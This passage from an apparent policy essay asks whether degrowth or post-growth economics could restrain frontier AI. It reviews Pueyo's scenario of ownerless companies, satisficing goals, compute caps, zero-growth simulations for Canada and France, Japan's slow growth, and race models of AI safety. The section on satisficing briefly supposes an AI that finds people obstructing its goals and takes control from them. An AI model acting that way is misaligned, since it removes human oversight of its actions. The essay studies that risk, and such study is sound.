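AI cannot keep outgrowing the economy at this rate, though. An activity that takes up 1% of output and doubles every 27 months would take up about 13% after nine years if output grew by 2% a year. Long before that, developers would depend heavily on other companies' profits, on electricity and on customers with money to spend. A deep recession could slow frontier AI now, which it could not have done in 2013. But the slowdown would be accidental rather than a result of restraint, and a government desperate for recovery might respond by subsidising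 the industry.

### Companies that outgrow their owners

One commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested that socialist economic policies would help by weakening the profit motive for building AI and making it easier to fund unprofitable safety research. Salvador Pueyo, an ecologist in Barcelona, developed a much more radical version of this idea in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2018). Pueyo imagines that superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost everything, appears in a neoliberal economy, where governments mainly serve markets and avoid interfering with them. Things go badly in this thought experiment even though it assumes that engineers have already solved the technical problem of making AI pursue the goals they give it.

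The reason is a kind of natural selection among companies. Companies grow mainly by reinvesting the earnings they keep, so those that keep the most come to dominate. For all companies together, Pueyo writes retained earnings as

retained earnings = *F*(*R*, *L*, *K*) − *wL* − (*i* + *δ*)*K* − *g*

where *F* is production, which uses natural resources *R*, labour *L* and capital *K*. Companies pay wages *w*, returns *i* to the households that own or lend them capital, and net taxes *g*, and they lose *δ* to wear and tear. Superintelligence lets companies push each of these costs towards its minimum. Wages fall to what workers need to survive, or to nothing if machines are cheaper. AI replaces senior managers. Companies negotiate their taxes with governments that increasingly leave decisions to machines.

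Owners lose too, because companies that pay them grow more slowly. If two companies of the same size earn 10% a year on their capital, and one pays half of that to shareholders while the other reinvests everything, the second will be four times as large as the first after 30 years. In Pueyo's scenario, companies with no human owners outcompete the rest and eventually produce mostly for one another. GDP may keep rising while people get nothing from it. No programmer has to choose growth as the goal, because competition favors the companies that pursue it.

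Pueyo finds some hope in the prospect that the rich would lose their place along with everyone else, because it gives them a selfish reason to support a different economy. Pueyo proposes changing which companies succeed. Each company would score itself on its treatment of workers and the environment, and perhaps on how dangerous its software is. Independent auditors would ideally check the scores, and customers and governments would favour the companies that did well. Pueyo adds in passing that weaker competition might slow technological change.

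The scenario depends on extreme assumptions, as Pueyo acknowledges. Shareholders can usually replace a board that never intends to pay them, and courts enforce their rights. At first, frontier developers also need far more money than they earn, so they have to promise returns to investors. The selection Pueyo describes would become a serious danger only if companies no longer needed outside capital and governments no longer enforced the law against them.

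In the thought experiment, the problem also comes more from competition between companies than from any national growth goal. Companies in a stagnating economy still try to grow, largely at one another's expense, so a government could stop targeting GDP without removing this competitive selection.

### Would AI learn to want growth?

O'Neill and colleagues argue that the alignment problem, the difficulty of making AI act as people intend, is partly economic. They say that developers who build AI in an economy devoted to endless growth will in effect train it to pursue endless growth, perhaps at humanity's expense.

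An economy's growth goal probably has little direct effect on what an AI model learns. No developer rewards a model for raising GDP. Models learn first from text, then from people's ratings of their answers and from automatic checks, such as whether a program runs. If a Danish cooperative trained a coding model on the same text and tests as a Californian company, it would probably get much the same model.

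The economy has more influence through companies' incentives. A company that earns money from users' attention may train its model to keep them talking. One that fears losing its lead may cut testing short, and businesses may keep the AI agents that earn the most and discard the scrupulous ones. A post-growth economy could weaken these pressures if it changed how companies make money. The technical problem would remain, because developers who wanted a modest, public-spirited AI might not know how to build one.

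O'Neill and colleagues mainly suggest giving AI satisficing goals, which means having it meet several minimum needs within limits instead of pushing one goal as far as possible. A satisficing AI that managed a city's water would try to supply every home, keep bills affordable and leave enough in the river, and it would gain nothing from doing far better on any one of these. They propose the Doughnut as the set of targets, and they find it harder to imagine a catastrophe from an AI with that task than from one told to maximise GDP.

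Several goals with limits are probably safer than one goal without limits. But satisficing restrains an AI only when it is close to meeting its targets, and the world is far from meeting the Doughnut's. Humanity has crossed seven of nine planetary boundaries, and billions of people cannot meet their essential needs. An AI told to fix all of that would have years of very ambitious work to do, and might find that people were obstructing it. The Doughnut limits things such as carbon and water use. A safe version would also need to limit how much control the AI could take from people, which alignment researchers find hard to specify.

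### Caps on energy and compute

Caps do not depend on an AI's goals. O'Neill and colleagues propose limits on data centres' energy use, or "compute budgets", alongside high taxes on environmental damage. Their main aim is to prevent rebound effects, in which greater efficiency leads people to use more of something, but a tight cap would also be restraint in the sense used here.

A fixed energy cap would slow frontier AI without stopping it. The energy efficiency of leading AI chips has doubled about every 23 months, and at that rate the same electricity would support about 40 times as much computation after ten years. If training compute grew only as fast as efficiency, it would rise by 44% a year instead of nearly fivefold. Algorithms also improve, and between 2022 and 2024 the smallest model that could pass a fixed mark on a standard knowledge test halved in size every 3.3 months. A government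 would have to keep lowering the cap to hold capabilities steady.

A developer under a cap on total data-centre energy could serve fewer customers and use the saved electricity for training, so restraint would require a separate limit on training. A cap in one country could also lead developers to move data centres abroad.

### Do non-profits and governments race?

O'Neill and colleagues want to end the arms race between technology companies by turning the leading laboratories into collectively owned non-profits with a social purpose. They also see a strong case for nationalising AI development or creating an international laboratory like CERN, the European particle physics centre.

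Non-profit status alone does not ensure restraint. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and created a profit-making arm in 2019, largely because it needed more money than donors would give. In Pueyo's scenario, non-profits are the most dangerous competitors because they can reinvest everything. Owners who could decide to stop would help, as would funding that did not depend on staying ahead. Workers' cooperatives might not provide either, since their members' jobs would depend on the next model.

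A government can afford to stop developing frontier AI. It could also end the race between the country's laboratories by taking them all over. But governments race against each other too, and they have spent enormous sums on arms races. O'Neill and colleagues quote Aschenbrenner's remark that letting a start-up build superintelligence is like letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. The comparison is a better argument for public control than for caution, since the American government built the bomb and the Soviet Union tested its own four years later. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post thought companies were more likely than a nation at war to settle for limited, tool-like AI.

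O'Neill and colleagues strongly prefer such tools, which help people with particular problems, to agents that make decisions on their own. Their example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and leaves scientists to decide how to use the predictions. They also cite a proposal by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for a "scientist AI" that explains the world without acting in it. A society that guaranteed everyone a job would have less need for agents that replace workers. But the same post-growth programme would have AI take over data entry, dangerous work and routine logistics, and much of that requires a system that acts. A tool can also become an agent if someone writes a program that repeatedly prompts it for the next step and carries out the answer.

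A post-growth society might still want frontier AI. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that AGI could work out what people need and how to provide it with few resources, which would answer an old objection to economic planning. They imagine a democratic socialism in which AI offers policy options and citizens vote on them. A government that believed this would have a reason other than growth to want AGI, perhaps soon.

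The largest gap in the proposals concerns other countries. O'Neill and colleagues would treat AI as a global commons, a shared resource governed under common rules by many overlapping institutions. This describes how countries might cooperate once they had agreed to, but not what a post-growth country should do if a rival refuses, how it would defend itself against stronger AI, or how it would pay for access to foreign models. The proposals could make a country more willing to accept mutual restraint, but they would not protect it if it held back alone.

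### Is pausing AI like degrowth?

In 2024 a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum argued that the case for pausing AI and the case for degrowth deserve the same treatment. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI. The contributor wrote that they dismiss degrowth by saying that growth is beneficial and impossible to stop, but complain when critics say the same about AI. A search of the forum returned 22 results for "degrowth" and 5,287 for "AI".

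The charge of inconsistency is fair against anyone who has rejected degrowth without looking at the evidence. But one proposal could still be right and the other wrong, because the same form of argument can have true premises in one case and false ones in the other. Critics of the comparison replied that climate change is very unlikely to kill everyone, whereas AI might. Supporters of degrowth answered that climate change is only one of several ecological dangers, and that a collapse could do permanent damage without causing extinction.

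A pause on frontier AI seems more feasible than degrowth. People usually resent losing something they have, as they would under degrowth, more than missing a future gain, as they would under a pause. A pause would also directly affect a handful of companies, most of them in two countries, whereas degrowth would change work, housing, transport and pensions for hundreds of millions of people. Even then, growing economies elsewhere would still produce much of the world's pollution.

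*AI risks are not fundamentally unique* challenges the idea that a pause on AI is a smaller request than degrowth. If AI comes to replace most human labour, it could account for nearly all growth, and stopping it would be like stopping technology itself. A pause today would then resemble a pause on electricity in 1880. The comparison is strongest for a long halt just before a growth explosion, and much weaker for a short delay or a halt that leaves existing AI in use, since a pause in 1880 would have denied people most of electricity's benefits. Still, as AI's share of growth rose, the economic cost of a pause would get closer to that of degrowth, so a pause may be easier to agree on now than later.

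Timing is another reason not to make restraint wait for a new economic system. Pueyo warns that reform has to come before society depends too heavily on automated companies to change course, possibly well before superintelligence. O'Neill and colleagues report that the median forecast on the forecasting website Metaculus for the first general AI system was 2062 in 2020 and 2032 in April 2026. If the later forecast is roughly right, about six years remain to replace an economic system that no national government has begun to replace. A government could limit training compute much sooner, without having to give up growth.

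## Can a rich economy stay stable without growth?

Restraint on frontier AI would have to last for years, and a government facing mass unemployment or a wave of bank failures would probably abandon it for anything that promised a recovery. To hold back AI, a country without growth would therefore need to keep its economy stable. The main dangers are that people lose their jobs, borrowers cannot repay their debts, and a small group ends up owning almost everything.

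### Daly's steady state

Herman Daly set out a design for a stable economy without growth in *Steady-State Economics* (1977). He later compared the limit on resource use to the Plimsoll line, the mark on a ship's hull that shows how deep it can safely sit in the water. A crew can balance the cargo and still sink the ship by loading too much. Similarly, markets can direct resources to their most profitable uses without limiting the total used.

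The auction of extraction rights would limit total extraction. Daly's government would also set a minimum income, a maximum income and a ceiling on personal wealth. Without growth, one person's gain is more often another's loss, so people would care more about how society divided its output. The government would also hold the population steady by giving everyone tradable rights to have children. This idea drew heavy criticism, but it matters little now because birth rates in almost every rich country have fallen below replacement without it.

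Private firms would still decide what to produce and what to charge. Daly proposed starting with limits close to current levels and tightening them gradually, which would give firms and households time to adjust.

Daly also expected trouble from foreign competition. A cap on resource use makes a country's goods more expensive, so producers in countries without a cap can undercut them. He wanted tariffs to offset the difference, and tighter controls on money crossing borders.

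### Why flat output threatens jobs

A rich economy depends on growth most urgently for employment. Output equals hours worked times productivity (output per hour), so if productivity rises by 1.5% a year and output stays flat, hours worked must fall by about 1.5% a year. After ten years, productivity is 16% higher and the same output takes 13.8% fewer hours. The effect on workers depends on how the reduction in hours is shared among them. The table starts from a 35-hour week and 5% unemployment.

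| What happens over ten years | Working week | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's hours change | 35 hours | 18% |
| Everyone works less | 30.2 hours | 5% |
| Everyone works less, and the workforce shrinks by 0.5% a year | 31.7 hours | 5% |

Unemployment would probably get worse, because unemployed people spend less, firms then sell less, and more workers lose their jobs. Growth normally prevents this by creating new jobs about as fast as rising productivity eliminates old ones.

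Sharing out the work doesn't have to cut anyone's pay. If hourly wages rise with productivity, a 30-hour week at the end of the decade pays about as much as a 35-hour week did at the start, and workers take the gain as free time. But employers often prefer fewer people on longer hours, since each extra employee costs money to recruit and train. According to an article in Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, some Canadians would accept less pay for shorter hours, but their terms of employment don't allow it. Belgium, France, Germany and the Netherlands have laws that give employees more say over their hours.

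A country can also move workers into nursing, teaching and other jobs where productivity rises slowly. That keeps people employed, but their wages usually have to come from taxes. Pensions and care for the old also depend on growth in their own ways.

A less obvious problem is that an economy without growth needs less investment. Suppose a country's buildings and machines are worth three times its yearly output. To grow by 2% a year, it must add 2% to that stock, which takes 6% of output. Without growth, it only has to replace what wears out. The builders and engineers who did the extra work then need other customers, so households must save less or the government must spend more. Otherwise, total spending falls and the economy shrinks.

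### Can borrowers pay interest if nothing grows?

Some critics of modern banking argue that interest forces an economy to grow. Banks create money when they lend, but borrowers owe that money plus interest, so these critics conclude that someone must always borrow more.

The argument leaves out what banks do with the interest. Suppose firms owe a bank 100 and pay 5 a year in interest. If the bank pays all 5 to its staff, depositors and shareholders, and they spend it on the firms' products, the firms have the money for next year's interest and the debt stays at 100 indefinitely. But if the bank keeps 1 of every 5 to build up its capital, the firms must borrow the shortfall, and after 20 years they owe about 122. With flat output and stable prices, their debt keeps rising relative to output.

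Mathematical models of whole economies largely support this reasoning. Kallis and colleagues report that positive interest rates are compatible with zero growth if all profits from interest go to households. But they also cite a study of ten historical economies with little or no growth, where interest-bearing loans did cause trouble. Rulers sometimes responded by cancelling debts or banning compound interest.

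An economy that can balance in theory might still have repeated crises. The American economist Hyman Minsky argued that good times encourage firms and banks to take on too much debt, which eventually causes a crash. Adam Barrett, a researcher at the University of Sussex, modelled this idea in *Stability of zero-growth economics analysed with a Minskyan model* (2017) and found that a zero-growth economy was generally no less stable than a growing one.

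A more detailed simulation produced less reassuring results. In *Implications of zero-growth economics analysed with an agent-based model* (2025), Terry-Doyle and Barrett simulated individual households, firms and banks, each following simple rules. They compared productivity growth of 2% a year with zero growth, and firms less willing to borrow with firms more willing. They ran each combination 100 times and studied a century of each run. They defined a crisis as a period in which output shrinks by more than 3%, and its severity as the total loss beyond that threshold.

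| Productivity growth | Firms' appetite for debt | Chance of a crisis each year | Average severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Lower | 0.15% | 0.69% |
| 2% | Higher | 0.46% | 1.08% |
| None | Lower | 0.74% | 2.75% |
| None | Higher | 0.66% | 2.44% |

Crises are rare in every case, at most about one in 135 years. Part of the difference is arithmetic, because an economy with no average growth needs a smaller shock to shrink by 3%. The simulation also has no government to support spending in a slump. Even so, the greater severity is a concern for restraint on frontier AI, because a single deep crisis could end it.

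In normal times, unemployment was lower in the zero-growth economy, workers received a larger share of output, and firms owed less relative to GDP. But large, old firms dominated their markets for longer, and incomes were less equal among workers.

The low unemployment may depend on how Terry-Doyle and Barrett produced zero growth. They stopped productivity growth, so their model doesn't test whether workers lose jobs when productivity rises and output stays flat. Their economy resembles one that has stopped adopting labour-saving technology more than one that shares out the gains as free time.

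### Would the rich end up owning everything?

The economist Thomas Piketty warned that inequality tends to rise when the return on capital exceeds economic growth. Kallis and colleagues put the historical return at around 5% a year. Suppose the owner of a fortune earns 5%, spends two-fifths of that return and reinvests the rest, so the fortune grows by 3% a year. After 30 years, the fortune is 1.3 times as large relative to the economy if the economy grows by 2% a year, and 2.4 times as large if the economy doesn't grow.

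Slow growth does not make this inevitable, because returns may fall as capital accumulates, especially where machines cannot easily replace workers. A firm with nine drivers has little use for a tenth delivery van. AI that could do the driving would remove that limit, and owners could keep earning high returns as they added capital.

In the past, policy has also affected inequality more than growth has. Kallis and colleagues point out that inequality rose after the 1980s while economies were growing. It had fallen earlier in the century because two world wars destroyed wealth and led governments to redistribute income. To limit inequality, Kallis and colleagues suggest wealth taxes, worker ownership and strong trade unions. A yearly wealth tax of 3% would stop the fortune in the example from growing, provided its owner could not move it abroad.

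### Simulating Canada and France

Two larger simulations test whole packages of policies. Tim Jackson and Peter Victor, two of the best-known post-growth economists, built LowGrow SFC for Canada. Jackson and Victor (2020), in *The Transition to a Sustainable Prosperity*, use it to compare three futures between 2017 and 2067:

- The base case continues current trends.
- The carbon reduction scenario adds a carbon price, electric road and rail transport, and cleaner industry.
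- The sustainable prosperity scenario adds shorter working hours, more green investment, larger payments to poor households and slower population growth.

In the sustainable prosperity scenario, growth slows to zero. Shorter hours keep people in work, and income inequality falls. Household debt falls too, while public debt rises. Kallis and colleagues describe the rise as sustainable, although Jackson and Victor are among the review's authors. Greenhouse gas emissions fall by 86%, against 75% in the carbon reduction scenario, according to York University's *Is a Four-Day Work Week the Secret to Saving the Planet?*

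*LowGrow SCF* (Jackson and Victor, 2019) also scores each future on a single index, and only the score for sustainable prosperity improves. The index combines income per person, inequality, working hours, household debt, public debt, unemployment and environmental damage, according to slides from *No growth by design* (Victor, 2020). Someone who cared mainly about income could weight these measures differently and prefer another future.

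The Green group in the European Parliament commissioned the French simulation, Eurogreen, from a team at the University of Pisa. In *Feasible Alternatives to Green Growth*, D'Alessandro, Cieplinski and colleagues run it from 2014 to 2050, with new policies starting in 2019. "Green growth" combines clean energy with incentives for automation and energy efficiency. "Social equity" keeps most of the energy policies but drops the incentives for automation. It cuts the working week from 35 to 30 hours within five years and adds a job guarantee, under which the state hires up to 300,000 unemployed people a year at the minimum wage. "Degrowth" adds a wealth tax and assumes that consumption and exports fall.

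The Gini coefficient in the table measures income inequality from 0 (everyone has the same income) to 100 (one person has it all).

| France in 2050 | GDP growth | Unemployment | Gini coefficient | Public deficit, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current trends | About 1% | 11.4% | 34.3 | 0.7% |
| Green growth | About 1% | 13% | 35.2 | 1.5% |
| Social equity | About 1% | 2% | About 28 | Above 3% |
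| Degrowth | −0.7% | 7% | 23.9 | Above 3% and rising fast |

In the degrowth scenario, unemployment falls from about 10% and the Gini coefficient falls from 32.7, even though output shrinks. The social policies account for most of both improvements. Unemployment is even lower in the social equity scenario because people spend more and firms need more staff.

The cut in working hours is almost exactly what the earlier arithmetic required over ten years. But France makes it only once, and productivity keeps rising, so a country with flat output would need to cut hours again in the following decade.

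Both scenarios with a job guarantee keep the deficit below 3% of GDP, the EU's limit, until 2040. In the degrowth scenario, the deficit then climbs steeply, mainly because GDP is shrinking. Commenting on the results, O'Neill suggests that central banks could create money to help pay for the transition. France could not do that alone, because it shares a central bank with the rest of the euro area.

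In the green growth scenario, automation speeds up productivity growth but puts people out of work. They then spend less, so the economy grows no faster than under current trends. This result follows partly from the model's assumption that spending determines how much firms produce. Many economists would expect lower prices and new industries to create other jobs over three decades.

### What the simulations leave out

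Standard climate scenarios, like post-growth models, have some of their conclusions built into their assumptions. Edwards, Brockway and colleagues (2025), in *Towards modelling post-growth climate futures*, observe that these scenarios assume growth throughout the century, even in rich countries, and associate slower growth with conflict and weaker innovation.

For the question of AI restraint, the most serious omission in these simulations is the rest of the world. Eurogreen counts imports and exports but does not simulate trading partners. Kallis and colleagues say that national models in general need to account better for trade, capital and currency flows. Neither simulation includes a foreign competitor that adopts much better technology.

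Suppose a country exports 30% of its output, and rivals with stronger AI force its exporters to cut their prices by 10%. The country produces as much as before, but its exports now buy fewer imports, which leaves it poorer by 3% of output. Imported medicines, fuel or computer chips might become harder to afford. If exporters refused to cut prices, they would lose customers and lay off workers instead.

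A wealth tax pays for part of the French degrowth scenario, but investors who expected lower profits and higher taxes might move their savings to Switzerland or New York. If a country with its own currency lost enough capital, the currency would fall and imports would become even more expensive. D'Alessandro and colleagues accept that European rules and financial links could limit what France could do, but argue that these constraints would not change the direction of the policies' effects. That seems right for shorter working hours but less so for the wealth tax, because its revenue depends on rich people staying.

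Kallis and colleagues raise the possibility of post-growth clubs, in which several countries adopt the same policies and penalise those outside. Capital flight would be a much smaller threat to a club containing most of Europe than to France alone, but the club's firms would still have to compete with American and Chinese ones.

### Three decades of slow growth in Japan

Japan has grown very slowly for longer than any other rich country. Property and share prices collapsed in the early 1990s, and output has since grown by about 1% a year or less. Output per person grew by a little under 1% a year up to 2019, roughly half the American rate.

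Much of the gap reflects ageing. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, Gustavo Ventura and Wen Yao calculated that output per working-age adult rose by 32% in Japan between 1998 and 2019, compared with 30% in the United States. Japan's output per worker rose by only about a tenth, because many more women and older people took jobs, often part-time.

There was no mass unemployment. The rate rose from about 2% in 1990 to a peak of about 5.5% in 2002 and was back below 3% before the pandemic. Average working time fell by about a fifth, from roughly 2,000 hours a year in 1990 to 1,600 in 2020. Shorter hours thus offset part of the rise in productivity, which would otherwise have meant faster growth or fewer jobs. But much of the reduction came from part-time jobs with low pay and little security. Such irregular jobs grew from about a fifth of employment to more than a third, and average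 wages barely kept up with prices.

Other social outcomes were mixed. Life expectancy rose from 79 to 84 years, among the highest in the world, and crime stayed low. Suicides jumped by about a third in 1998, after a banking crisis, and stayed above 30,000 a year until 2011. Many people who left school or university during the worst years never found secure careers.

Japan's economy was stagnating, and nobody had designed it to do without growth. Governments spent heavily on public works, and the Bank of Japan cut interest rates to almost zero and created money to buy bonds. From 2013 the prime minister, Shinzo Abe, made reviving growth his central promise. Public debt rose to more than twice GDP. No law capped total resource use, and the country imported nearly all its oil and gas.

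Japan also benefited from growth in the rest of the world. Japanese firms sold cars and machinery to expanding markets in America and China and built factories there, and income from foreign investments supported living standards at home. Japan's record is good evidence that a cohesive rich country can live with very slow growth for decades. It is weaker evidence that a country could stay stable if its total output were flat and its workforce were not shrinking, and weaker still that rich countries could stay stable if all their economies stopped growing.

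### Susskind and Parrique on whether degrowth is feasible

The British economist Daniel Susskind argues in *Growth: A Reckoning* that degrowth would mean a deliberate recession, and that no real society would choose it. Timothée Parrique, a French economist who supports degrowth, replied in a long review, *A response to Daniel Susskind*. He concedes that the movement still has no widely accepted definition of degrowth after 20 years, and that the economy would have to get smaller.

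Susskind and Parrique disagree about whether planning changes what a recession does. For Susskind, "recession" describes any fall in economic activity, whatever its purpose. Parrique compares degrowth to throwing some furniture overboard to save a ship. He expects shorter hours, guaranteed jobs, redistribution and reforms to taxes and money to prevent the damage a recession usually does.

The French simulation partly supports Parrique, since unemployment falls in it even as output shrinks. But firms cancel investments as soon as they expect lower sales, whereas a government may need years to set up a job guarantee. A country would therefore have to build these institutions while its economy was still growing or at least stable, before most voters saw why it needed them.

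Susskind also thinks growth can continue because it comes from ideas, which have no physical limit. Parrique replies that Susskind confuses what might be possible in thousands of years with what countries can do in the next few decades. He says no country has ever reduced its total ecological footprint while its economy grew.

On politics, Susskind remarks that even Jesus could not persuade everyone to give up their possessions. Parrique admits that he can't think of many places where a politician could win an election on degrowth, but he replies that societies often do things they once thought impossible. He cites France, where taxes and benefits reduce the gap in living standards between rich and poor from 18:1 to 3:1, and the Covid-19 pandemic, when governments shut down much of daily life. The French example is stronger because it has lasted, whereas people accepted lockdowns as a temporary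 emergency and governments borrowed heavily to replace lost incomes.

Susskind wants governments to steer technological progress with taxes, subsidies, laws and social norms, so that growth does less harm. On that view, a country could restrain frontier AI without solving the problems of a zero-growth economy. But his suggestions for raising growth include computers that do research partly on their own. Anyone who relied on those for future growth would find frontier AI especially hard to give up.

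### What forgoing stronger AI would change

The arithmetic of flat output also shows what a country would lose by forgoing stronger AI. Suppose productivity would grow by 1% a year without stronger AI and by 1.5% with it, a difference within the OECD's range. The table also includes a more extreme case of 3%. It again covers ten years and assumes a constant workforce, starting from a 35-hour week and 5% unemployment.

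| Productivity growth | Flat output, shared work | Flat output, unchanged hours | Full use of the gain to produce more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.7-hour week | 14% unemployment | Output up 10% |
| 1.5% | 30.2-hour week | 18% unemployment | Output up 16% |
| 3% | 26.0-hour week | 29% unemployment | Output up 34% |

A country that can share out work gives up an hour and a half of free time a week if it forgoes the modest gain and nearly six hours if it forgoes the dramatic one, time it could also have used to staff hospitals and schools. A country that cannot share out work avoids four percentage points of unemployment by forgoing the modest gain and 15 by forgoing the dramatic one. Stronger AI is therefore most valuable to a zero-growth society when its institutions work well and most disruptive when they do not.

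If machines displaced fewer workers, a job guarantee would be cheaper and there would be less pressure to keep cutting hours. Limits on how far machines could replace workers would also help maintain wages' share of income. But the government would have less output to tax, and any increase in spending on one group would have to come more directly from another.

These effects depend on the country also refusing to use stronger models from abroad, and even then existing AI would keep displacing some workers. If its trading partners adopted the stronger models, its exporters would still face cheaper competition. The exporters' workers could lose their jobs to foreign automation, and the extra output that might have allowed shorter hours would go to other countries.

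## Would firms keep building stronger AI in a slow economy?

If a society stopped seeking growth, its firms would still compete, and competition might force them to keep improving their technology. In *Fear of stagnation?* (2017), the economists Oliver Richters and Andreas Siemoneit count a pressure as a growth imperative only if resisting it has "existential consequences", such as leaving a firm unable to cover its costs. A growth driver only makes growth attractive, so a firm can ignore it and survive.

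The need for profit does not force firms to grow. The owners of a bakery that makes a profit of €60,000 a year can live on all of it and make the same next year without expanding. Competition does not force growth either, as long as every firm uses the same methods, because a firm that covers its costs and pays its owners reasonably can stay in business. In a 2003 simulation, firms that refused to grow eventually went bankrupt, but Richters and Siemoneit object that the simulated owners never draw less money in a bad year, whereas real owners would.

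Once one firm uses a new technology to make something more cheaply, its competitors have to invest in that technology or lose their customers. In *Growth imperatives*, a later version of this argument, Richters and Siemoneit (2019) conclude that innovation traps both households and firms in a cycle of investing to become more efficient.

### Two firms and a cheaper method

Suppose two bookkeeping firms, A and B, each process a million invoices a year and charge €10 per invoice. Wages cost €8 per invoice and everything else costs €1, so each firm makes €1 million. An AI system then comes on the market that costs €2 million, lasts four years and cuts wage costs to €5 per invoice. A firm that buys it has total costs of €6.50 per invoice instead of €9. If only one firm buys it, that firm cuts its price to €8.50 and the other has to match. If both buy it, competition drives the price down to €7.50.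 The table shows yearly profits in millions of euros, with A's first.

| | B keeps its old method | B buys the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its old method** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 2 |
| **A buys the AI system** | 2, −0.5 | 1, 1 |

Buying is better for A whatever B does, and a firm that keeps losing half a million euros a year will close. If both buy, each invests €2 million and earns the same profit as before. Customers save €5 million a year, the AI supplier receives €1 million, and workers lose €6 million, three-eighths of their total wages.

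Slow growth makes the pressure worse. In an expanding market, firm A could use its advantage to serve new customers, and firm B might have a few years to catch up. In a flat market, A can only grow by taking customers from B.

It is not yet clear how strong this pressure is. TechSpot's *The AI boom is happening at seven companies* (2026) reports a finding by Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, that AI has not paid off financially for American companies outside the technology industry. The example shows that this could happen even if AI cut costs a great deal, since customers would get the savings. But Slok has also pointed to limited productivity gains, which suggests that many firms have not yet cut their costs by much.

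Richters and Siemoneit think machines keep replacing workers largely because energy is cheap and labour is expensive, so they propose limits on resource use. Such limits may work less well for AI. If a kilowatt-hour of computing at €0.20 replaces an hour of work at €30, a tenfold rise in electricity prices would not change a firm's decision. A limit would have to be tight enough to make computing scarce.

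### From using AI to training it

The bookkeeping firms need only AI as good as their competitors', not frontier AI. If nobody trained stronger models, the pressure on these firms would ease once they had all adopted the existing ones. Developers are in a different position because they sell the technology that other firms feel forced to buy.

A developer with sales of $20 billion a year might spend $8 billion on serving customers and $10 billion on training, leaving a profit of $2 billion. If it alone stops training, its profit rises to $12 billion in the first year, but customers then start leaving for better models. If sales and the cost of serving customers both halve every year, profits fall to $6 billion, then $3 billion, and total about $24 billion. That equals 12 years of profit at the old rate, so the owners might do quite well even though the company would disappear.

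Long contracts change this. If the developer has to pay $4 billion a year for data centres whether or not it trains models, it earns $8 billion in the first year and $2 billion in the second, then loses $1 billion in the third. Debt has the same effect. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which get almost all their income from their models, therefore come close to having a true growth imperative. Google could rely on advertising income for years, although better AI from a competitor might eventually threaten its search engine too.

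If all developers stopped building stronger models at the same time, none would lose customers to a better model, and all would save the cost of training. Their profits might rise until cheaper copies caught up. Each developer therefore has a commercial reason to accept a halt that binds all of them, but a strong reason to avoid halting alone.

### How a race lowers caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and influential model of how competition affects safety. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins,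 while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the team also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster if it wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when

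*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

and the risk of disaster is 1 − *s*. Teams choose complete safety if *μ* is at least *e* × *n*. The table gives the risk of disaster when *μ* is 1.

| | Enmity 0.5, capabilities unknown | Enmity 1, capabilities unknown | Enmity 1, capabilities known to all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 50% | 67% |
| Five teams | 60% | 80% | 83% |

In the model, having more teams and more enmity between them increases the danger. So does information about rivals' progress, because a leader that knows a rival is close behind will cut back on safety to stay ahead. A slow economy could raise enmity if a company that lost the race had no other growing business to turn to. The model is very simple. It has a single winner, and teams can get ahead only by being more capable or less careful.

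*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses the same scenario as Gan's model of a single laboratory, but with three laboratories. Each decides how much of its compute to spend on stronger models, keeps 5% for safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. A laboratory that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, and a one-year lead over a rival multiplies its odds against that rival by 2.5.

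| | Compute spent on stronger models | Months to finish | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| The prize no longer depends on speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| One rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| One rule, with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

A racing laboratory slows down by another month only if doing so lowers the total hazard (the sum of the monthly risks) by at least 0.083. Under a common rule, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough. Most of the difference comes from the prize, and the rest from each laboratory counting only a third of the danger it creates.

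These figures illustrate how a race works but do not measure a real one. Gan assumed that racing laboratories spend half their compute on stronger models, then set the strength of the prize incentive to produce that share. The model therefore can't show that the prize drives real companies. If full-speed development carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, a shared rule cuts the risk to about 4%.

One laboratory acting alone can reduce the risk substantially, though by less than a common rule would. If it slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals cut their research only from 50% to 35% of compute, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That 18-point drop is 27% of the reduction from a common rule. Gan's formulas imply that the slower laboratory's chance of winning the prize drops from one in three to about 1%. The expected value of its business falls by about a fifth, while each rival's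 more than doubles, because the rivals are more likely both to survive and to win.

### What slow growth does to the prize

Slow-growing economies usually have low interest rates, which make investors more patient. In Gan's model, though, cutting the yearly rate from 3% to 1% has little effect on the reduction in hazard that a racing laboratory demands, which falls from about 0.083 to 0.078.

A smaller market for AI might not slow the race either. If slow growth halved both the winner's prize and the losers' earnings, each laboratory would face the same choice as before. The winner's share of the industry's value matters much more. In the basic case, that share is half. If it were a quarter, the laboratories would use 8% of their compute for stronger models and the risk would be 49%. At three-quarters, they would use 95% and the risk would be 81%. Rules that let customers switch easily between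 AI suppliers could therefore reduce the risk more than a weak economy would.

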